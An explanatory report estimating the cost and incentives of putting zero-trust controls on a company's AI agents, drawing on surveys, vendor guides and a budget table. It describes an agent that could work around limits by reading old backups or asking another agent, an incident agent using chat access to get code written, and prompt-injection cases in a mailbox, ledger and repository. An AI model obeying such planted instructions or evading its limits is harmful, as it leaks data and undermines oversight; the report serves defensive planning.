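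Other explanations are harder to rule out. A company that uses AI heavily will probably give it more access and have more occasions for something to go wrong. A security leader may also decide after an incident that the AI had too much access, which would put the company in the over-privileged group. Teleport also found that 72% of the organizations that were confident in their AI deployment reported an incident, compared with 33% of the others. Confidence probably doesn't cause incidents, but heavy use of AI could produce both. The survey is decent evidence that companies grant broad access, but much weaker evidence of how many incidents they would avoid by restricting it.

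Sixty-seven percent of the organizations reported relying heavily on static credentials, such as passwords and long-lived keys. These credentials keep working long after a task ends, and a thief could use them for just as long. The figure doesn't show how many agents share a login, since a static key can belong to one agent or to twenty.

In 43% of the organizations Teleport studied, AI changed company systems at least monthly without human oversight, and another 7% couldn't say how often this happened. This is the closest figure to a count of agents that the security team doesn't know about. Teleport didn't count those agents, and interviews with security leaders would be a poor way to do so. About a fifth of the organizations had no formal rules for governing AI, a further 22% had only informal guidelines, and 3% had automatic controls that could prevent an action.

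### Who pays for a restriction

Economists and computer scientists have studied why organizations neglect security even when they know how to improve it. *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), by the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson, gives an example from banking. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal from a cash machine, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and suffered waves of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

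Anderson and Tyler Moore wrote in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) that a system is especially likely to fail when the people who guard it don't suffer from the failure.

The same thing can happen inside one company. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack through the payroll agent's mailbox access would cost the company $2 million, and that removing the access would lower the yearly chance of an attack from 2% to 1%. The company would save an average of $20,000 a year. Payroll would spend an extra 150 hours a year looking up explanations by hand, which would cost $7,500 at $50 an hour. The restriction is worth having, but payroll's budget shows only the $7,500, and no budget shows the $20,000 because it consists of losses that didn't happen.

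A security team has the opposite bias. Its managers will have to explain a breach, but they don't lose the 150 hours, so they may ask for restrictions that aren't worth the lost time. In Teleport's survey, 52% of respondents said that decisions about AI security were moving toward platform and infrastructure teams. Those teams see more of the practical problems a restriction causes. But they also have to keep systems running and satisfy developers, which gives them reasons to grant broad access.

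According to Osborn and colleagues, Google found a partial remedy. It let people keep using applications that didn't meet the new rules, but put pressure on the applications' owners, who could fix the problem and were accountable for the exception until they did. This couldn't work for applications without official support, because Google had nobody to pressure.

### Why the last part stays undone

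In Gartner's survey, 56% of respondents said they were pursuing zero trust primarily because it was cited as an industry best practice. An organization with that motive has much of what it wanted once it can tell its board, customers and insurer that it has a zero-trust strategy. It can say this before it covers the remaining half of its systems, even though covering them would reduce its risk further.

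Senior managers also have trouble seeing what they are paying for. Anderson and Moore compare the software market to the market for used cars, in which buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one and so won't pay extra for quality. A board can verify that the company bought a gateway, but it can't easily verify that a designer's laptop no longer reaches the payroll server. In Gartner's survey, the head of technology, the chief executive, the president or the board sponsored 59% of zero-trust programs, so the people judging whether the work is done are often far from the technical details.

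Better measurements would help, though many organizations think they already have them. Among organizations that had fully or partly implemented a zero-trust strategy, 79% measured their progress, and 89% of those (about 70% of all implementers) also measured risk. But Gartner warns against reusing metrics from other security programs, since these often don't measure what zero trust is meant to change, such as how far malicious software can spread through a network.

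After its early success, Google stopped collecting some of its measurements, and management's support declined. Each remaining group of users needed a different fix, and a manager who funded one could claim a much smaller achievement than the manager who had moved half the company's computers in a year.

Work that crosses departmental lines can also lack an owner from the start. GAO told the departments of Commerce and Health and Human Services to document who was responsible for what in their zero-trust efforts. The Defense Department's Inspector General recommended that the National Guard Bureau coordinate with the Army and the Air Force, whose networks carry its systems. The bureau's chief agreed, but the auditors decided that the planned actions wouldn't satisfy the recommendation and left it unresolved.

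### When a shortcut is reasonable

Skipping a security precaution can save people more time than they would lose to the attacks it prevents. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research made this argument about ordinary computer users in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year, and each victim spends ten hours recovering. Advice that prevented the attack completely would save the average user six minutes a year. If following it took more than about one second a day, users would lose more time to the advice than to the attack.

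Herley's limit of one second of effort a day is based on a loss of ten hours per victim. A company loses far more than that when a salary table is stolen, so the limit doesn't apply to a payroll clerk who approves an agent's requests, though his method still does. The clerk spends twenty minutes a day on approvals, or about 77 hours over a working year, and the company should be able to name a loss that justifies that time.

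Leaving the hardest systems for later can be sensible too. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002) that a company shouldn't always spend the most on its most vulnerable information, because protecting it may be so expensive that the same money does more good on moderately vulnerable systems. The Defense Department could use this argument to defend its decision to begin with ordinary office technology. But the argument assumes that the organization knows how vulnerable each system is and what its loss would cost. A company without an inventory can't make that comparison and may just be starting with whatever is easiest.

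Exceptions also keep a business running while engineers fix the underlying problem. Google used them to let untrusted devices onto a laboratory network and to accommodate equipment on which it couldn't practically install certificates. Exceptions also let staff immediately block a device that a new flaw had made dangerous, before security scanners could detect the flaw.

Exceptions make a system harder to understand. As they accumulated at Google, it became less clear why the system had refused a particular request, so even well-managed exceptions created work for the people who had to explain refusals.

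### What happens when a company refuses agents

A security team can avoid all these decisions by refusing to allow agents. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, argues against this in *Zero risk isn't the job*, writing that refusal leads to "shadow adoption", in which employees use agents without telling the security team. The company then has no record of what the agents do and generally no way to switch them off.

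Suppose a payroll clerk asks for an agent and the security team says no. A month later, with a deadline approaching, the clerk connects a personal AI subscription to the work mailbox. The agent uses the clerk's login, so the company's log records its actions as the clerk's. If a planted instruction gets the agent to send the salary table to a stranger, investigators will suspect the clerk first. By refusing the request, the company has ended up with an agent that has broad access, is missing from its inventory and runs under a policy exception nobody approved.

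The mechanism is believable, although Clinton gives no figures for how often this happens, and Anthropic sells agents, so it profits when security teams approve them. Google's employees kept using applications that "accidentally worked" without official support, and people who want an agent have a stronger motive than most. But a company can make unapproved use harder by blocking outside AI services on its machines and rejecting connections from unknown software. Refusing agents would work better in a bank that already does this than in a firm where anyone can link an outside service to their email.

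The argument also doesn't justify broad access. Clinton warns in the same passage that approving agents without controls leads to incidents, and recommends the narrowest capability that still completes the task. Anthropic usually gives a new agent to a small group, watches what it does and then expands access.

Clinton blames slow approval for most shadow adoption. At Anthropic, staff who weren't engineers built agents to check suppliers and answer security questionnaires, using an internal platform where the security team could see the agents. At another company, a quick way to get a limited agent may prevent more hidden use than a strict ban. But it would take staff time, because someone has to review requests before employees give up on the process.

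### Temporary and abandoned exceptions

An exception is temporary if someone owns it, it has an end date and the company logs its use. Suppose the payroll agent may read the clerk's mailbox while the company switches timesheet systems. The payroll manager owns the exception, which ends on June 30, and the mail server records each message the agent opens. In June the manager reads the log. If the agent opened 40 messages in April and none since, the exception can lapse. If it still opens a few every week, employees could send explanations of changed hours to a separate mailbox, and the agent could read only that one.

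If an agent's access has no owner, nobody can say what removing it would break, so people are afraid to remove it. If the access has no end date, it stays until someone decides to remove it. If its use isn't logged, the owner has to guess whether the agent still needs it. Google had to ask people what they were doing on its old network because it had lost that information.

Owners need the authority to accept the risk as well as a reason to want the access. Clinton describes accepting risk as a deliberate act by people with that authority, and adds that a risk list reviewed quarterly can't keep up with systems that change faster. Someone also has to read the log. Clinton cites a 2026 Ponemon Institute report in which organizations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider, which is far too slow for an agent that can work through every payroll record in minutes.

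End dates can also cause problems. If software closes the mailbox on June 30 while the manager is on vacation, the July payroll may go out with errors. Warning people weeks ahead, as Google did before their VPN access expired, would prevent most such surprises. The manager could also name a deputy who can extend the exception for a week, provided the log records who did it and why.

Some applications don't work with the Defense Department's tools for controlling administrator accounts. DoD CIO's *DoD Zero Trust Activities* tells components to manage these exceptions according to risk, with the goal of moving off the applications or shutting them down. The goal has no deadline, so components would do well to add one. The department has at least given tentative dates for operational technology, including fiscal 2033 for the advanced level in slides from the DoW CIO, so auditors will be able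 to tell whether that work is late.

A company should also reconsider an agent's exceptions whenever it changes the agent's model. Clinton describes an Anthropic agent that helps during system failures by reading logs, posting in the company's chat and drafting reports. In November 2025 Anthropic moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During a failure, the agent found the cause before any human arrived. It then used the chat to ask another agent, which could write code, for a fix.

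A person reviewed the repair before it took effect, and Clinton counts the episode as a success for the limits, which seems fair. But Anthropic had approved the chat access for a model that used it only to run the response, and the newer model used the same permission to get code written. If the payroll manager approves mailbox access for one model in January and the company replaces it with a better one in March, the exception should end in March, even if its expiry date is later.

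## An estimate for a company that restricts its agents

No company seems to have published the full cost of restricting its AI agents. Google says the industry is still in the early stages of adopting continuous authorization, in which a system decides before each action whether to allow it. A company that wants a budget figure has to list the work and guess how long each part will take.

For a hypothetical company with 5,000 employees, 300 internal systems and 150 agent workflows, such a guess comes to about 51 engineer-years over three years, or $12.8 million. (A workflow is a job that agents do repeatedly, such as the monthly payroll check.) Other plausible assumptions give a cost of about $7 million to $23 million.

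### Two guides that list the work

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* introduced a framework with three levels of security and an eight-phase workflow for reaching them. SuanNi's *Zero Trust for AI Agents* lists the phases. A company first settles its requirements, checks where its models and software come from, and defines what each agent may do. It then defends against prompt injection, limits each agent's tools, and secures the agent's credentials and any memory it keeps between sessions. Finally, the company measures whether the controls work.

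Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) goes through the levels one by one. Even at the lowest, every agent needs its own cryptographic identity, credentials that soon expire, and rules that refuse anything nobody has explicitly allowed. The middle level, which Anthropic recommends for most organizations, adds a separate sandbox for each agent and logs that nobody can alter. The top level is for regulated industries and national security. (Anthropic's announcement and Pomerium use different names for the upper two levels.)

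Anthropic expects the requirements to rise, so that today's top level becomes the middle one and today's middle level becomes the minimum. A company that budgets only for reaching a level will fall behind as the requirements rise.

The guide also proposes a test for any control: "does this make the attack impossible, or just tedious?" Rate limits and codes sent by text message fail because they only slow an attacker down. Sprinto's *Anthropic's Zero Trust Framework for AI Agents* explains that an attacker using AI pays little more for 10,000 attempts than for ten. Passwords and keys that never expire also fail the test.

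OpenAI covers many of the same topics in its August guide but says more about daily operation. A company using agents should record each agent's owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. The company should also keep a register of approved tools and review any tool that changes. An update may, for example, allow a read-only connector to edit records.

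OpenAI also wants companies to test tools in combination. Access to salary records and permission to send email may each be reasonable, but an agent that has both can leak the records.

In an emergency, staff have to be able to stop the agent and separately cancel its credentials. If they only stop the payroll agent, a token it has already passed to another service can still be used, and canceling the token doesn't stop work already under way. OpenAI recommends practicing both steps before giving agents much freedom.

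Neither company estimates the cost of any of this.

### Objections to Anthropic's framework

Rosenquist, in *Anthropic AI Security Framework is a Start but Fails to Deliver*, complains that Anthropic left out costs, disruption to the business and the time companies take to approve changes. He argues that the controls will probably be outdated by the time a company has them all in place. He also expects trouble from security products that don't work together. These complaints seem fair, and they apply to OpenAI's guide too.

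*Zero Trust, Zero Citations* criticizes Anthropic's guide for naming no authors and citing no sources. The guide's history jumps from a 1994 doctoral thesis to NIST's 2020 publication, skipping Kindervag and Google. It also says all US federal agencies must adopt zero trust by 2027, which confuses the military's deadline with the civilian one. The critic still considers the security advice competent, and the historical errors don't make controls such as short-lived credentials less useful. But without sources, a reader can't check which of the recommended controls have worked in practice.

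Other critics think the framework doesn't go far enough. Hardt (2026), in *Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test*, points out that short-lived tokens fail Anthropic's own test, because a thief can use a stolen token until it expires. A short life makes theft less rewarding but not impossible. Hardt would instead have each agent sign its requests with a private key that never leaves the agent. He is developing a protocol that works this way, so he has a stake in the recommendation. For a company whose agents still use permanent keys, tokens that last 15 minutes would be a large improvement.

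Hardt's other objection affects the budget more, because meeting it requires finer rules, which take longer to write. Anthropic's framework mostly covers whether an agent may use a tool, while Hardt wants the company to authorize the particular action. An agent with a payments tool could then send up to $3,000 to one named recipient, once, before Friday. Agentic Mesh's *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* makes much the same complaint and suggests short-lived permissions for single operations, such as running the tests in one code repository for the next five minutes. OpenAI's example of the lapsed subscription supports both arguments.

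### The base case

The company in the estimate has no zero-trust controls yet and wants to put all 300 of its systems behind them. Of these, 240 are easy to connect and 60 are hard. An engineer costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, and works 46 weeks. All of these figures are assumptions, and only the list of work comes from the guides.

| Work | Amount | Basis | Engineer-years | Cost |
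|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of agents and systems | 2 engineer-years | Assumed | 2.0 | $0.5 million |
| Shared identity, gateway and logging | 8 engineer-years | Assumed | 8.0 | $2.0 million |
| Easy systems | 240 at 2 weeks each | Assumed | 10.4 | $2.6 million |
| Hard systems | 60 at 12 weeks each | Assumed | 15.7 | $3.9 million |
| Policies | 150 at 1 week each | Assumed | 3.3 | $0.8 million |
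| Upkeep | 4 engineers for 3 years | Assumed | 12.0 | $3.0 million |
| Total | | | about 51 | $12.8 million |

That is about $860 per employee per year. Half of the engineering time goes into connecting systems, and the 60 hard systems take more of that time than the 240 easy ones.

Two engineer-years for the inventory allows about one working day for each system and workflow, which may be too little. In *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, a checklist from the security training organization SANS, Valenzuela (2026) writes that most organizations can't count the non-human identities they already have.

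The shared components replace whatever the agents use now. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes a common starting point on Red Hat's platform, where agents identify themselves with fixed secrets, their requests don't show which user they are working for, and some of the tools behind them share one key with broad access. A company can buy part of the replacement. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* announces a dedicated identity for each agent on Google's platform, separate from human identities and ordinary service accounts. If a purchase like this cut the shared work from eight engineer-years to five, it would save $750,000 minus the subscription price.

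The connections cost so much because each old system has its own way of granting access. In Red Hat's *The last mile* (2026), an engineer describes building a gateway that holds the powerful credentials and gives agents weaker, temporary ones. When someone asks an agent for a file, the gateway allows it only if both the person and the agent have access. If an employee with access only to personnel files asks an agent limited to finance and engineering, the gateway refuses because their permissions don't overlap. This check prevents the confused-deputy problem, in which a user gets a program with more access to do something the user isn't allowed to do.

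The gateway then has to translate that answer into a form the target system accepts. Amazon's file storage is easy, because Amazon can issue a credential that works only for certain folders and enforce that limit itself. Slack doesn't offer such narrow credentials, so the gateway would have to inspect each call and block the forbidden ones. Red Hat had built only the Amazon connection when it published the account. The company's hard systems would be harder to connect than Slack. An example is a payroll program from 2005 with one administrator password that eleven other programs also use.

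The estimate assumes that a fifth of the systems are hard to connect, because Google found that the last 20% of its migration took disproportionate effort. Another company's share could easily be 10% or 40%. Each system that is hard instead of easy adds about $54,000, since an easy one costs roughly $11,000 to connect and a hard one $65,000.

Policies cost less than a company with thousands of agents might fear. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal published by the network company Cloudflare, bases each policy on a task. The policy for reconciling accounts, for example, might allow an agent to read three tables and post to one channel. The company writes that policy once and applies it every night, and two hundred agents doing the same job can share it. The estimate therefore has 150 policies for 150 workflows, however many agents run.

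The estimate assumes that each agent works for one person or one department at a time. An agent in a shared chat channel is harder to restrict. If one member is allowed to see revenue figures and another isn't, the agent must not use what it learned for the first to answer the second. Silverlock doesn't think anyone can yet build reliable end-to-end controls for this. A company could give each person a separate agent or limit the shared agent to what everyone is allowed to see, but either option would be less useful.

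### A close match with the Justice Department

The $860 estimate is fairly close to the $690 per user that the Justice Department requested for 2027, but that isn't good evidence that the estimate is right.

The Department of Justice's total and the estimate could match by chance, because they cover different things. About 90% of the department's requested increase is for software, whereas the estimate contains only labor. For its unclassified systems, the department is requesting $8.2 million for contract labor and has $8.5 million for existing staff. Together, these come to about $104 per user, or an eighth of the labor in the estimate. Including work by staff in the department's many bureaus would narrow the gap, but the request leaves it out. The department can also spread the cost of shared components over 160,000 people instead of 5,000, and it is mainly restricting people and devices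 rather than agents.

Parts of the request are more useful than the total. The software for unclassified systems comes to about $225 per user. At that price, the invented company would spend another $3.4 million over three years, raising its total to $16.2 million. It might spend less if it already has some of the products, or more if, as a small buyer, it gets a worse price than the Justice Department.

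As a rough check on salaries, the request's $8.5 million for 25 existing staff works out to about $340,000 each. At that rate, the 51 engineer-years would cost $17.5 million.

### Changing the assumptions

Each row of the table changes one thing and leaves the rest of the base case alone.

| Change | Basis | Three-year cost | Per employee per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Assumed | $12.8 million | $856 |
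| Hard systems stay on exceptions | Assumed | $8.9 million | $595 |
| Agents use only 100 of the 300 systems | Assumed | $8.5 million | $566 |
| AI coding tools halve the integration work | Assumed | $9.6 million | $638 |
| Staff already have zero trust on every system | Assumed | $8.3 million | $555 |
| Staff already have it, except on hard systems | Assumed | $10.3 million | $686 |
| Policies take three weeks each | Assumed | $14.5 million | $964 |
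| Engineers cost $340,000 a year | Documented at the Justice Department | $17.5 million | $1,164 |
| Software costs $225 per user a year | Documented at the Justice Department | $16.2 million | $1,081 |

Leaving the hard systems on exceptions saves $3.9 million at first. But if somebody spends half a day reviewing each of the 60 exceptions every quarter, the reviews cost about $400,000 over three years and reduce the saving to $3.5 million. The agents also keep their old, broad access to some of the systems that are hardest to protect. The company can decide for each system whether protecting it is worth $65,000. It would probably pay that much for the payroll program but not for the one that books meeting rooms.

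If no agent uses the 2005 payroll program yet, the company can also keep agents out of it until the controls are ready, which Google couldn't do with its staff. People can keep using the program as before, and the company loses only the work that agents might have done there.

If the agents need only 100 of the 300 systems, 80 easy and 20 hard, the company saves $4.3 million by not connecting the other 200. That is more than it would save by putting the hard systems on exceptions, so it should count the systems its agents use before it pays for connections. Silverlock recommends starting with one agent that does a limited job, such as a nightly reconciliation, and basing that agent's permanent rules on what it is observed doing. Under the base-case assumptions, an agent that uses three easy systems would take seven weeks of work, costing about $38,000, on top of the shared components.

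Prior zero-trust work helps less than one might expect. The table assumes that it halves the cost of the inventory and shared components, and the time needed for each system already covered. That saves $4.5 million if the staff program reached every system, but only $2.6 million if it stopped before the hard ones, as many do. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, argues that most organizations are still in the early stages of zero trust for their own staff. The company would also still need new policies for its agents, because a rule that lets a payroll clerk open an application doesn't specify which records an agent may change there.

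### Using AI to do the migration

Using AI coding tools to halve the integration work would save $3.3 million. No measured migration supports that figure, and the real saving could be much larger or smaller.

Much of the work suits a coding agent. It could write the software that connects the gateway to an old program, replace a fixed password with a temporary credential in hundreds of files, and run the tests. It could also read the old program's code to find out which permissions the program needs.

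But someone still has to review what the agent changes, because a mistake in access control can expose a system. OpenAI describes a coding agent asked to fix a bug in a private repository. The repository contains instructions to install an unapproved component and disable a security test. The company's rules should block both changes, and the agent should be able to propose a repair but not deploy it. An agent that rewrites access controls needs at least the same limits, so the migration should start by restricting that agent.

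Even if AI made every connection free, the rest of the base case would cost $6.3 million. AI might reduce that too by sorting through logs or drafting policies for people to check, but the payroll manager would still have to decide whether an agent may read about an employee's illness.

If the agents use only 80 easy systems and AI halves the integration work, the total falls to about $6.8 million. If instead engineers cost $340,000, each policy takes three weeks and the company buys software at the Justice Department's price, the total rises to about $23 million. Neither total includes the value of work that the agents can no longer finish.

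### Tasks that come back to people

Suppose each of the 150 workflows handles 100 tasks a week, and whenever a limit stops a task, an employee earning $50 an hour spends 15 minutes finishing it. If the limits stop 5% of the tasks, employees have to finish 39,000 tasks a year. Their time costs about $490,000 a year, or $1.5 million over the three years. All four inputs are assumptions, and the total is slightly too high because the limits wouldn't all apply from the first day.

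Each further percentage point of lost tasks adds about $290,000. At 44%, the lost tasks would cost as much as all the engineering in the base case. CaMeL's rules caused losses at least that large in the two reruns, but CaMeL is much stricter than the controls priced here, and its successors lose fewer tasks. A company that lost 44% of its tasks would also change the rules long before the three years were up.

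Still, extra engineering could be worthwhile, because reducing the loss by five percentage points is worth almost six engineer-years over the three years. The company could spend that time on finer permissions for the busiest workflows, or on separating messages about working hours from the rest of the mail.

The 15-minute figure also depends on somebody noticing that the task is unfinished. OpenAI recommends that the people running an agent be able to see which control blocked it and what evidence would justify an exception. Otherwise they may spend longer finding the cause than doing the task.

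### How long it would take

Dividing 51 engineer-years by the size of the team doesn't give a finishing date, because engineers spend much of a migration waiting for other people. The owner of a system has to agree to a change, try it and choose a week when a failure would do little harm. Audit mode also takes time, even when an engineer writes the rule quickly.

Suppose the inventory takes three months and the shared components another nine. The company then migrates 50 systems a quarter, 40 easy and 10 hard, because its departments can't test more than that at once. Each system spends a month in audit mode while the engineers prepare the next 50. All 300 systems are done after 30 months, and connecting them takes about 17 engineers.

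If AI halves the integration work, nine engineers can keep up the same pace, but the project still takes 30 months. The company could keep all 17 and prepare 100 systems a quarter, but its departments would then have to test twice as many changes. AI might help with the testing and shorten the nine months of building, but a system whose most important job is the yearly tax statements would still have to wait until January.

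Thirty months is probably optimistic. It allows no time for a department that refuses to cooperate, and Google was still moving its last specialized work after twelve years. Resilient Cyber blames slow migrations on old systems, infrequent opportunities to make changes, and internal politics. Better code helps mainly with the old systems.

A company that started now would finish in mid-2029, which gives some weight to Rosenquist's warning that the controls will be outdated by the time they are in place. Restricting the most dangerous workflows first makes sense, because a company that finishes those in the first half of 2028 gets most of the protection even if the requirements change before it reaches the rest. It should also keep the shared components independent of any one model or supplier, since replacing a gateway's rules is much cheaper than reconnecting 300 systems.

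### How agents differ from staff

The estimate is modeled on zero-trust migrations that covered people and ordinary software. The comparison works best for the old systems, where the cost doesn't depend on how capable the agent is. A payroll program that accepts only one administrator password is as hard to restrict for an agent as for a clerk.

Agents are easier to restrict than people in that they don't resent it. Google had to prepare its employees for the change and explain refusals to them. A company restricting its agents can change their permissions overnight without having to persuade them, and can pause them if something breaks.

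But friction still costs money. An agent that keeps retrying a blocked action uses up tokens, and *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* points out that attackers' agents have limited budgets too. People who rely on an agent can also resent its limits. If approvals for each of the 150 workflows took someone 20 minutes a day, they would cost about $1.7 million over three years at $50 an hour.

The number of agents can grow much faster than a workforce. Suppose the company has 600 workflows by the third year instead of 150. The extra 450 policies would take almost ten engineer-years and cost about $2.4 million. If the new workflows use the same 300 systems, the company has no more systems to connect, and the average cost per workflow falls from about $86,000 to $25,000. Four engineers might struggle to maintain 600 policies, though, which would make the real saving smaller.

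Faster change also makes upkeep harder to predict. Employees' jobs may stay much the same for years, but an agent can get a new model, tool or task in an afternoon, and OpenAI wants a new security review after any meaningful change. If each policy needs a one-day review twice a year, the reviews take about four of the 12 engineer-years set aside for upkeep. Monthly reviews would take more than 23 engineer-years.

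The comparison with staff is weakest for an agent that works around its limits. An employee who can't open a file usually asks for access or gives up, but an agent might find the same data in an old backup or ask another agent that has permission to read it. Resilient Cyber therefore separates hard boundaries, which a system enforces whatever the agent decides, from soft ones, which rely on the agent to obey. An instruction to ask before deleting files is a soft boundary, and the company shouldn't count it as a control.

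Silverlock's proposal shows what a hard boundary might look like. A reconciliation agent starts with permission to fetch a report from a payment company, read two ledgers, post a summary to the finance channel and open support cases with the payment company. Once it fetches the report, which contains protected data, the system removes its access to the payment company, including support cases, before letting it see the report. One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, but the software that runs its tools refuses. A separate network control also blocks a direct connection to the payment company.

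The agent can't regain the lost permissions during that task, even if a person approves. If it has a legitimate reason to open a support case, someone has to authorize a new task, which adds to the work handed back to people. Silverlock acknowledges that these broad rules will also block harmless actions. The rules also can't stop a leak through a destination that remains approved.

Two independent controls cost more to build and test than one, and the base case doesn't budget separately for attempts to bypass them. If engineers spent two days a year on such attempts for each of the 150 workflows, the work would take almost four engineer-years and add about $1 million over the three years. That is a lot to spend if a company's agents only read public documents, but little if they can make payments.
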